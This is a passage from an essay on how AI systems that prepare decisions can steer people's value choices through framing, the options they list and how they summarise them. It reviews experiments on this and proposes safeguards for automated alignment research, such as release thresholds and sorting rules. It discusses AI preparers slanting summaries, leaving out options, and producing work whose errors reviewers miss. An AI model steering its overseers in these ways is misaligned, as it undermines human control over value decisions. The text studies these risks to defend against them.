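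Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested this on Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities, rather than text, for other software to use. They gave it the disease problem many times in October 2026. Jev chose the sure programme in 100% of responses to the version worded in lives saved and 97% of responses to the version worded in deaths. Someone who looked only at the choices would conclude that framing hardly affects Jev.

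Counting deaths did change the probabilities behind those choices. It raised the probability that Jev gave to the gamble by 34.31 percentage points on average. The sure programme's probability fell from roughly 95% to roughly 60%, but Jev always returns the option with the highest probability, so it usually still chose the sure programme. The change could matter a lot in practice. If a company's software acted on Jev's choice whenever its probability was above 80% and otherwise asked a person, the wording would determine whether a person saw the decision at all.

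Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for this. In a rewritten version of the problem, the loss frame lowered the probability of choosing the gamble by 10.67 points. The order of the options also mattered in another task, where Jev chose between eliminating one risk completely and making a larger reduction in total harm. It chose the larger reduction in 99.6% of responses with one order and 65.6% with the other.

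Framing also affects the advice of models that write text. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that the category of advice (yes, no or uncertain) differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, although the probabilities were identical. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. Giving a model more facts does not reliably solve the problem. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), the models could open cards with further information before choosing, but the frame gap was within 10 points in only 6 of 18 comparisons, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. The same paper cites research by Ge and colleagues that found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, largely insensitive to such wording. The effect evidently depends on the model,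 so the lead should ask for any recommendation twice, in separate sessions with opposite wordings, and give little weight to either answer if they differ.

### Warnings and corrections

The obvious remedy, telling people that an AI system is biased, has worked poorly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

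In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings in two experiments with 2,582 people. Some participants learned of the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their attitudes. Most participants did not notice the bias or its effect on them. Warning labels on a flattering chatbot also failed to reduce its influence, and changed only what people thought of the chatbot (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026).

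Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that the assistant influenced people more than similar suggestions shown as static text. Perhaps people persuade themselves as they work a suggestion into their own sentences. If so, a lead who answers a consider-the-opposite prompt with autocomplete on could end up believing the reasons it suggests.

Writing help can also blur a view somebody already holds. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a study in which people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of a model raised the proportion of essays that took no side by 68.9%. In a separate test, models that were supposed to correct only the grammar of essays also changed some of their claims. The lead should therefore write the reasons without help, even if they are rough.

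### Deciding before seeing the advice

Experiments with AI advice have mostly asked people to commit in advance to an answer rather than to criteria. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske gave 130 people two puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People without help got 33.0% right, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 48.8%, and those who could first answer alone and then consult it got 66.7%.

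Most of the last group's advantage came from ChatGPT, which always gave accurate answers and which they consulted about twice as often as the other group did. Their first answers were only 38.5% correct, so the result supports deciding first less strongly than it appears to. Deciding first seems to have made people more interested in the advice, and that interest could do harm if the adviser were slanted.

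People who decide first also change their minds readily. The investors in the stock experiment all ranked the companies before the conversation, and 47.1% changed their ranking. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own assessment moved on average about halfway towards the AI system's, and they moved further under time pressure. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad. When a biased AI system disagreed, they switched their answer about a third of the time.

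A written exchange rate at least leaves a record of any later change, but the lead has to write it before the conversation begins, because even a short conversation can change a person's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. The chatbot had large effects in this small sample, making people stricter or more lenient, and the change was larger two weeks later. People did not realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and found it no more convincing than a neutral one.

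Advice can also make people less willing to say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated that answer, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy only partly restored it. A lead who wrote down a range of 100 to 200 has no settled preference between policies A and B, and might forget this once the system offers a confident answer.

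### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Some designers have tried removing the recommendation. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some saw an AI system's verdict, some could explore the evidence without a verdict, and some had no AI help. Accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who saw a verdict accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people with no AI help, even when they knew more about the task. People who saw only the evidence did not reliably differ from those with no AI help in how much evidence they required, though a small difference is possible. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw a bare verdict.

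Other tests of this design have had mixed results. In an earlier experiment, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people estimated whether a price was low, medium or high, and evidence without a recommendation improved their decisions. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in a later experiment, where people had to request the evidence for and against each option and seldom engaged with it. The lead's page should therefore show both sides without a click, since the evidence can't help if the lead doesn't read it.

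Offering a list of options instead of one recommendation may not free people from the preparer's influence either. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 critical care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An expert panel had already rated every possible treatment. The physicians worked without help on one case and saw the advice of an imperfect AI system on the others:

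| What the physicians saw | Decisions that the panel rated optimal |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

Only the difference between the recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically reliable. The more useful result for option sets is that physicians chose treatments on the list of options to consider 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% when they had no list. The list had about as much influence when its treatments were poor. With a single poor recommendation, physicians often switched to a similar but better treatment, perhaps because one proposal is easier to question than three. The study had expert ratings of the treatments, and there are none for policies A, B and C, but a list could well have the same influence on that choice.

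Asking people to find the assumptions behind a proposal seems more promising. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a piece of writing before they judged its draft. Some identified the plan's hidden assumptions, some imagined changing one of its steps, and some did both. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Doing both had no clear extra benefit, and participants overestimated how much imagining a change helped. An organisation should therefore not choose its prompts by asking leads which ones they like, or assume that four remedies together work better than two.

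### Which steps to take away from the preparer

Each remedy has a step where the AI preparing the decision can regain its influence. Most of the assignments below are inferences from these experiments, because nobody has tested a whole procedure of this kind.

| Remedy | Step that the AI system could still influence | Who should carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the criteria first | The conversation before the lead writes the exchange rate | The lead, alone, before opening a chat |
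| Getting rival option sets | The test of an option that the rival model proposed | A colleague, or the rival model under a colleague's supervision |
| Describing options in several frames | The wording around the counts and the choice of stories | A simple script for the counts, and a colleague for the stories |
| Considering the opposite | The questions, and any reasons it suggests | A colleague for the questions, and the lead for the reasons |

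People can easily overlook how a rival option is tested. Suppose a second model proposes policy C and the first system tests it. If the first system writes a clumsy clarifying question for the chatbot to ask, users may give up, and policy C might refuse 700 legitimate requests instead of 250. Policy C would then look worse than policy A, even though the second model had supplied the kind of rival option the lead wanted. A colleague should at least read the question and a few of the resulting conversations.

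A few lines of ordinary code can print both counts for every policy, so no one has to write them up, and the code cannot adapt its wording to the lead. For the stories, a colleague can draw complaints at random and quote them unedited, which also avoids the flattening effect of summaries.

These arrangements take time, and badly designed ones can backfire. *Who Does What?* cites research in which steps meant to force people to think made them rely on the system more, and mentions physicians who grow tired of alerts. If the organisation can take only one of these steps, it should probably have the lead write the exchange rate alone, which takes a few minutes and protects the one input the lead is there to supply.

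### What more capable systems could change

In the experiments with stocks, writing assistants and moral scenarios, researchers set the system up to push people in a chosen direction. The results show how far people move in response, but not how often a system would push them without instructions. The audits of summaries come closer to measuring that, because nobody told the browsers to tone the news down, but they measured changes in text and not in anyone's decisions.

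More capable systems may steer people more effectively, but this is only an inference. A system that could predict which description would sway a particular reader could choose that description, and some evidence suggests that models can make such predictions. Pilli and Nallur asked models to predict each participant's choice from demographic details and the earlier conversation. The results were mixed, but the conversation made the predictions significantly more accurate in several cases. The GPT-4 models did better than the newer GPT-5, so this skill does not simply rise with general ability.

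Reasoning models could also help the lead. If they are less sensitive to gain and loss wording, their recommendations will depend less on how the lead phrases a question. But they might still write more persuasive summaries, because resisting a frame and using one to influence someone else are different abilities.

Remedies that rely on the reader noticing something, such as warnings and reflection prompts, seem the most likely to weaken as AI systems write better. An exchange rate that the lead wrote down beforehand, or a sentence printed by a script, does not depend on how persuasive the system is. Both still depend on the counts being right, which will be harder to check as AI systems run longer and more complicated tests.

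## Applying the remedies to value choices in automated alignment research

Alignment researchers make value choices at four points. They define what counts as misaligned, for instance whether a chatbot has failed if it consoles a grieving user with a kind exaggeration. They choose which errors to tolerate, as the research lead does in the invented refusal-target example. They decide which lines of research get staff and computing power, and they decide when the evidence is good enough to release a model.

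All of these are normative decisions. Suppose somebody thinks that releasing a misaligned model would be 50 times as bad as needlessly holding back a safe one. If p is the chance that the model is misaligned, the expected harm of releasing it is 50p and the expected harm of holding it back is 1 − p. This person should release the model only if p is below 1/51, or about 2%. Researchers can try to estimate p, but the factor of 50 is a value judgment.

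### Who makes these choices now

AI systems already do much of the work that surrounds such choices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company tracks the figure because AI systems might go from collaborating with people to leading the work, by making consequential decisions such as which direction research should take.

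Both companies say that people still make those decisions. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. In the about 400,000 coding sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

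METR, an outside nonprofit that assesses AI models, broadly agrees. It studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but understood that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

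These reports describe who makes the decisions in much more detail than who prepares them. A person who approves a research plan has decided what to do, even if an agent wrote the plan and the two alternatives presented with it.

One of Anthropic's experiments shows how much can depend on the choices left to people. People chose the problem, which was how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rubric that determined what would count as success. Agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed about 23% in roughly a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

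### How people come to resemble a funding body

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) explain in detail how this division of labour could fail. They imagine a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish whether the next one is safe. The programme produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to deceive anybody.

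Their argument starts from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. For example, researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they study stand-ins such as honesty tests and then have to judge how much the results reveal about the model's behaviour in the world. Steering a body of research is another such task. Scientists in other fields usually find their mistakes by trying again, but a mistaken safety assessment could put a dangerous model into use before anyone noticed the error.

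Training could make the remaining errors harder to find. Agents trained on human ratings learn to produce work that reviewers approve of, so their mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. This training probably also affects how agents present value choices, since a memo that busy people sign without complaint will earn good ratings whichever option it favours.

Correlated evidence is a further problem. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next agent is safe but all rely on one theory of how agents behave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 20% chance that the agent has a hidden objective, and that each result is twice as likely from a safe agent as from a dangerous one. Ten independent results reduce the chance to about 0.02%. If the ten share one assumption so completely that they amount to a single result, the chance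 is still 11%. A person whose limit is 2% would release the model in the first case and hold it back in the second, without any change in values.

Bowkis and colleagues expect that, as automation advances, agents will propose the research directions and the measures of success, and increasingly assemble the safety assessments. People would evaluate the results, steer at a high level and allocate resources, much as a funding body evaluates what its grants have produced. A funding body can refuse proposals, but it usually chooses among those that reach it, and it relies on the applicants' descriptions of them. When agents also invent the measures of success, they partly decide what counts as misaligned, and a flaw in one measure spreads to all the research that optimises for it.

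Bowkis and colleagues consider ways to improve human review, such as structured deliberation, adversarial review and making agents point out their important decisions. They think these will probably not be enough, because human judgment is fundamentally limited. The remedies for framing have the same problem on questions of fact, since writing down a limit of 2% does not help if the estimate of 0.02% is wrong. The problem matters less for the choice of 2%, because that choice has no independent correct answer for people to miss.

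### Where judgment is scarce

Carlsmith is more hopeful in an April 2025 essay. Much alignment research resembles normal science, in which people run experiments and check the results, and they have a fairly good record of evaluating that kind of work. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people check it mainly by thinking about it. Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical research first, then using the large supply of automated labour to test and improve the methods for evaluating everything else.

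Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. When people read a colleague's paper, they often have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to do good research, but comparable evidence about an AI system is harder to get. Rival option sets and separately written frames supply a little such evidence, because they show that no single system controlled both the list of options and its description. They don't make policy C easier to judge.

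Carlsmith suggests that agents could carry on with their work while people evaluate it and intervene only if they find a problem. This suits factual research better than value choices, where it would make the agents' own assumptions the default.

A reader of the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that ordinary empirical science also depends heavily on conceptual work, and expected that some empirical alignment researchers are not measuring what they think they are. This fits Dung's view that the field's findings often contain value judgments. If both are right, a laboratory that automates its experiments will also hand over some value choices, probably without listing them anywhere.

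Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sees judgment as the main bottleneck. Africa divides research into specified technical work, open-ended technical work, turning vague concerns into precise questions, and strategic judgment. In March 2026, Africa expected AI systems to do nearly all of the specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, but not to replace human judgment about questions and strategy within 18 months. As carrying out research takes less effort, choosing its direction becomes more valuable. Africa suggests that an AI system can help by generating 20 ways to make a concern precise, which a person then evaluates. Because the AI system has prepared that person's options, the most valuable human work is the most exposed to framing.

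Africa calls the quantitative evidence on turning concerns into questions thin. Some Anthropic results suggest that models' research judgment is improving quickly. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, and asked models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, and another copy of Claude did the judging. It also measured progress towards a goal the researcher had already set, and a model could become much better than people at reaching goals without settling which ones are worth pursuing.

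### Whether people can delegate the evaluation of values

Testing whether a model breaks a rule is easier to delegate than writing the rule, because a tester has a standard to compare the model's behaviour with. Part of the argument against delegating the standard itself is that human values are, by definition, values that people hold, so people have to endorse the standard at some point. People are still the source of these values, though they may express them badly or overlook their implications.

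A sceptic could answer that the meeting is unnecessary if an AI system can predict what the committee would say. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes a related goal of building a model that matches people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well.

Prediction can't fully replace the committee, however, because people would still have to convene it sometimes to check the predictions. Even a perfect predictor wouldn't remove the effect of framing. If the committee would choose policy A after one summary and policy B after another, the predictor would correctly forecast both choices, and somebody would still have to decide which summary the committee ought to read.

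Another argument for delegation is that no rule covers every situation, so whoever applies a standard needs some discretion, as civil servants do. People could give that discretion to an AI system that handles unforeseen cases predictably and accepts correction. This seems reasonable when people have already endorsed the standard. But they can correct the system only if they see some of the unforeseen cases, so they would have to keep sampling its decisions.

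The most practical approach combines the two kinds of judgment. People first answer questions about difficult cases. An AI system turns their answers into a draft standard and works out what that draft would require in other cases. People then criticise the draft, and the system points out where a criticism contradicts an earlier answer. AI systems are good at tracing a standard's consequences through hundreds of cases, but only people can say whether they accept them. The weak point is the list of difficult cases, because a system that chooses all of them can steer the standard. People should therefore contribute some cases of their own.

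### The refusal-target decision from start to finish

The invented refusal-target example can illustrate the whole sequence. Suppose the research lead, a colleague who handles users' complaints, and a security specialist now share the decision. The test's mix of requests matches real traffic.

Before seeing any results, each of them works alone to write down criteria and an exchange rate. The complaints colleague writes 120 wrongful refusals per harmful request, the lead 200 and the specialist 500. The first AI system then proposes policies A and B, and a separately trained model proposes policy C using the lead's brief. The complaints colleague adds policy D, which works like C but lets health workers identify themselves through a hospital account. In supervised tests, policy D stops 96 harmful requests and wrongly refuses 200 legitimate ones.

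When the three merge their lists, they can drop policy C, since D stops as many harmful requests and refuses fewer legitimate ones. If anyone's criteria had included privacy, they would have had to keep C, because D asks some users to identify themselves. A script then prints the number of harmful requests stopped and legitimate requests refused under each policy. Someone outside the group writes a second account of the background from the test results rather than the first system's text.

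Each person then writes reasons why their leaning might be wrong and decides alone. At their written rates, the policies cost the following, in wrongful refusals:

| Exchange rate | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (complaints colleague) | 960 | 870 | 730 | 680 |
| 200 (research lead) | 1,200 | 1,350 | 1,050 | 1,000 |
| 500 (security specialist) | 2,100 | 3,150 | 2,250 | 2,200 |

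Two of them choose D and the specialist chooses A. The break-even rate between A and D is 400, so the group can see that it disagrees about whether stopping one more harmful request is worth more than 400 wrongful refusals.

The group still needs a rule for choosing one policy. It could use the middle rate, 200, which selects policy D. With an odd number of people, the policy selected this way also wins a majority vote against any other single policy, because any two policies have at most one break-even rate. Everyone with a rate above it prefers one policy, everyone below it prefers the other, and the person with the middle rate is always in the majority. The group could instead let its strictest member decide, which would select policy A. Choosing between these rules is also a value choice, and the group should make it before anybody reveals a rate. Under either rule, the people whom the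 chatbot refuses have no vote.

The times in this table are rough estimates, since nobody has tested the whole procedure:

| Step | Estimated time | Likely failure | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person writes criteria and a rate | 20 minutes each | Somebody's number anchors the others | The rates are nearly identical, or their date is later than the results |
| Separate models propose options | 30 minutes for one person to write the brief | The models share a blind spot | Every option appears on both lists |
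| People add options and merge the lists | 30 minutes each | People accept what the models listed | Options from people never reach the final list |
| A second party writes the other frame | 45 minutes for one person | The second account merely answers the first | Both accounts cover the same topics in the same order |
| Each person considers the opposite and decides alone | 20 minutes each | People give stock answers | The same reasons recur in unrelated decisions |
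| Each person records the reasons for the choice | 5 minutes each | People justify the choice with new criteria | A reason refers to a criterion that is on no dated list |

For three people, this comes to about five hours of human time, plus whatever the tests of new options require. The signs justify a closer look, but some will have innocent explanations. For example, two lists may be identical because both are complete.

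### Choices without an exchange rate

A single number works for choosing which errors to tolerate, but the other value choices need different criteria. To decide what counts as misaligned, people can write verdicts on ten cases, including the case of the kind exaggeration, before they read the AI system's proposed definition. They can then check which verdicts the definition would overturn. For research funding, they can set aside a share of the budget for each concern before any proposals arrive, including concerns that no current project addresses.

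People can set thresholds for release decisions, and AI companies already have some experience with them. Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for concluding that AI has "dramatically" accelerated progress, which Cotra summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026): progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said that it might soon meet this threshold, but Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

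Fixing the threshold in advance didn't prevent these disputes, but it narrowed them to whether progress had doubled. Otherwise, people might have argued about whether a doubling mattered. A company could narrow the disputes further by naming in advance who will judge whether it has crossed the threshold, and on what data. Outsiders can do only part of this job if the company controls what they may publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

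A threshold's effect also depends on what it measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each laboratory should adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan notes that loss does not reflect the later training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company that relied on loss alone could therefore stay within its limit while its models became much more capable.

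Framing can also affect the evidence that people compare with a threshold. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. A neutral summary of the answers would not have corrected for how the questions were framed.

### What each remedy keeps in human hands

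The four remedies protect different parts of a decision:

| Remedy | What it keeps with people | What the preparer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the criteria first | The aims | The options and the figures |
| Getting rival option sets | Part of the agenda | How well each option does in tests |
| Describing options in several frames | The description | Which facts anyone measured |
| Considering the opposite | The final weighing | Everything people read beforehand |

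Writing down the aims is the most important step. There is little experimental evidence that committing to aims in advance reduces bias, but if people don't decide how much of one aim they would give up for another, the wording of the summary may determine that trade-off. Applying their values only when they make the final choice might be enough if they have one short, fair page to read. But with a long document from a system that has learned to win approval, nobody, including them, could tell whether the choice came from their values or from the document.

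People also need a source of options other than the preparer, because however carefully they weigh the options, they cannot choose a policy that nobody listed. The source can be a person or a second model. In the invented example, the best policy for two of the three people came from a colleague who answers complaints. A second model is most useful when the possibilities are too technical for people to think of. Whatever the source, people should keep the right to reject every option and ask for others. This gives them more control, just as a funding body has much more control if it can commission research than if it can only choose among applications.

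Describing options in several frames and considering the opposite are helpful but not essential. Printing both counts takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave it out. A person has to make the final choice, but can make it well without a prompt.

The remedies can also give false assurance, for example when models trained on the same data agree, or when an assistant fills in the reasons on a form. Criteria that an AI system drafted may be the most dangerous, because people will defend them as their own. Organisations can guard against false assurance by counting how often the whole procedure changes a decision, as well as how often the consider-the-opposite prompt does. A useful procedure should sometimes produce an option that the first system missed, or a written rate that favours a different policy from the one favoured in that system's summary.

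### Hundreds of choices a week

The full procedure takes five hours, which is practical for one important decision. If AI systems raised 300 such choices a week, it would take 1,500 hours, or the full working time of about 38 people. Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers who face large volumes of AI-generated work may feel pressure to hurry, which makes them more likely to miss mistakes.

The easiest way to save time is to settle recurring questions once. In the invented example, the three people's rates run from 120 to 500. If another choice between wrongful refusals and similar harmful requests has a break-even rate outside that range, such as 40 or 900, all three would agree on which option to choose, and a script can apply their answer. They need to meet only when the break-even rate falls within the range. The rates apply only to harms of a similar kind, so a rate that people wrote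 with fraud in mind should not be used to decide how a chatbot handles questions about weapons.

The organisation can sort the remaining choices by their stakes and by how easily it could reverse them:

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | A standing rule, with random checks | The short version |
| High stakes | The short version, with a date for review | The full procedure, with no action until people decide |

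In the short version, one person writes down a rate, reads both counts for each option and decides. This might take 30 minutes. Suppose 10 of the 300 choices get the full procedure, 60 get the short version and 230 follow standing rules. If the organisation also picks 10 of those 230 at random and checks them with the full procedure, the week's work takes about 130 hours, a little more than three people can do.

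Sorting cuts the time needed by over 90%, but it also depends on value judgments. Whether a choice is reversible depends on whose position people consider. A company can retrain its chatbot next week, but a patient who waited hours for a drug dose can't get those hours back. People can also disagree about the stakes. One choice might slightly inconvenience 100,000 users, while another carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously harming a million people. The first affects more people on average, 100,000 compared with 100. But anyone who sorts by the worst possible outcome, or by how badly each person suffers, would send the second choice to the full procedure first.

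If an AI system sorts the value choices, it determines which ones people see. It could then steer the research by leaving some out, as the first system in the invented example did with policy C. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in safety assessments. An agent could pick out the few most important papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would have to trust the agent's judgment of what is important.

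People should therefore write the sorting rule themselves, with examples, before they see the week's choices. Two separately trained systems can then apply the rule, and a choice should get the more demanding treatment if either system recommends it. Any person or AI system should be able to move a choice to more demanding treatment, but only a person should be able to move it to less demanding treatment.

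Random checks will catch some of the remaining mistakes, though slowly. If 5% of the choices under standing rules deserved more attention, ten random checks a week would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one in a given week and about an 87% chance over four weeks. That is soon enough to improve the sorting rule but too late to stop a particular mistake, so the organisation shouldn't rely on random checks for anything it can't undo.

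Small choices can also add up to a large one. Suppose that AI systems make fifty adjustments to a chatbot over several months, and each causes 12 more wrongful refusals per 10,000 legitimate requests. Each adjustment would seem too small to call a meeting about, but together they add 600 wrongful refusals per 10,000, as many as policy A causes in total. Someone should add up such changes every month and put them through the full procedure as a single choice.
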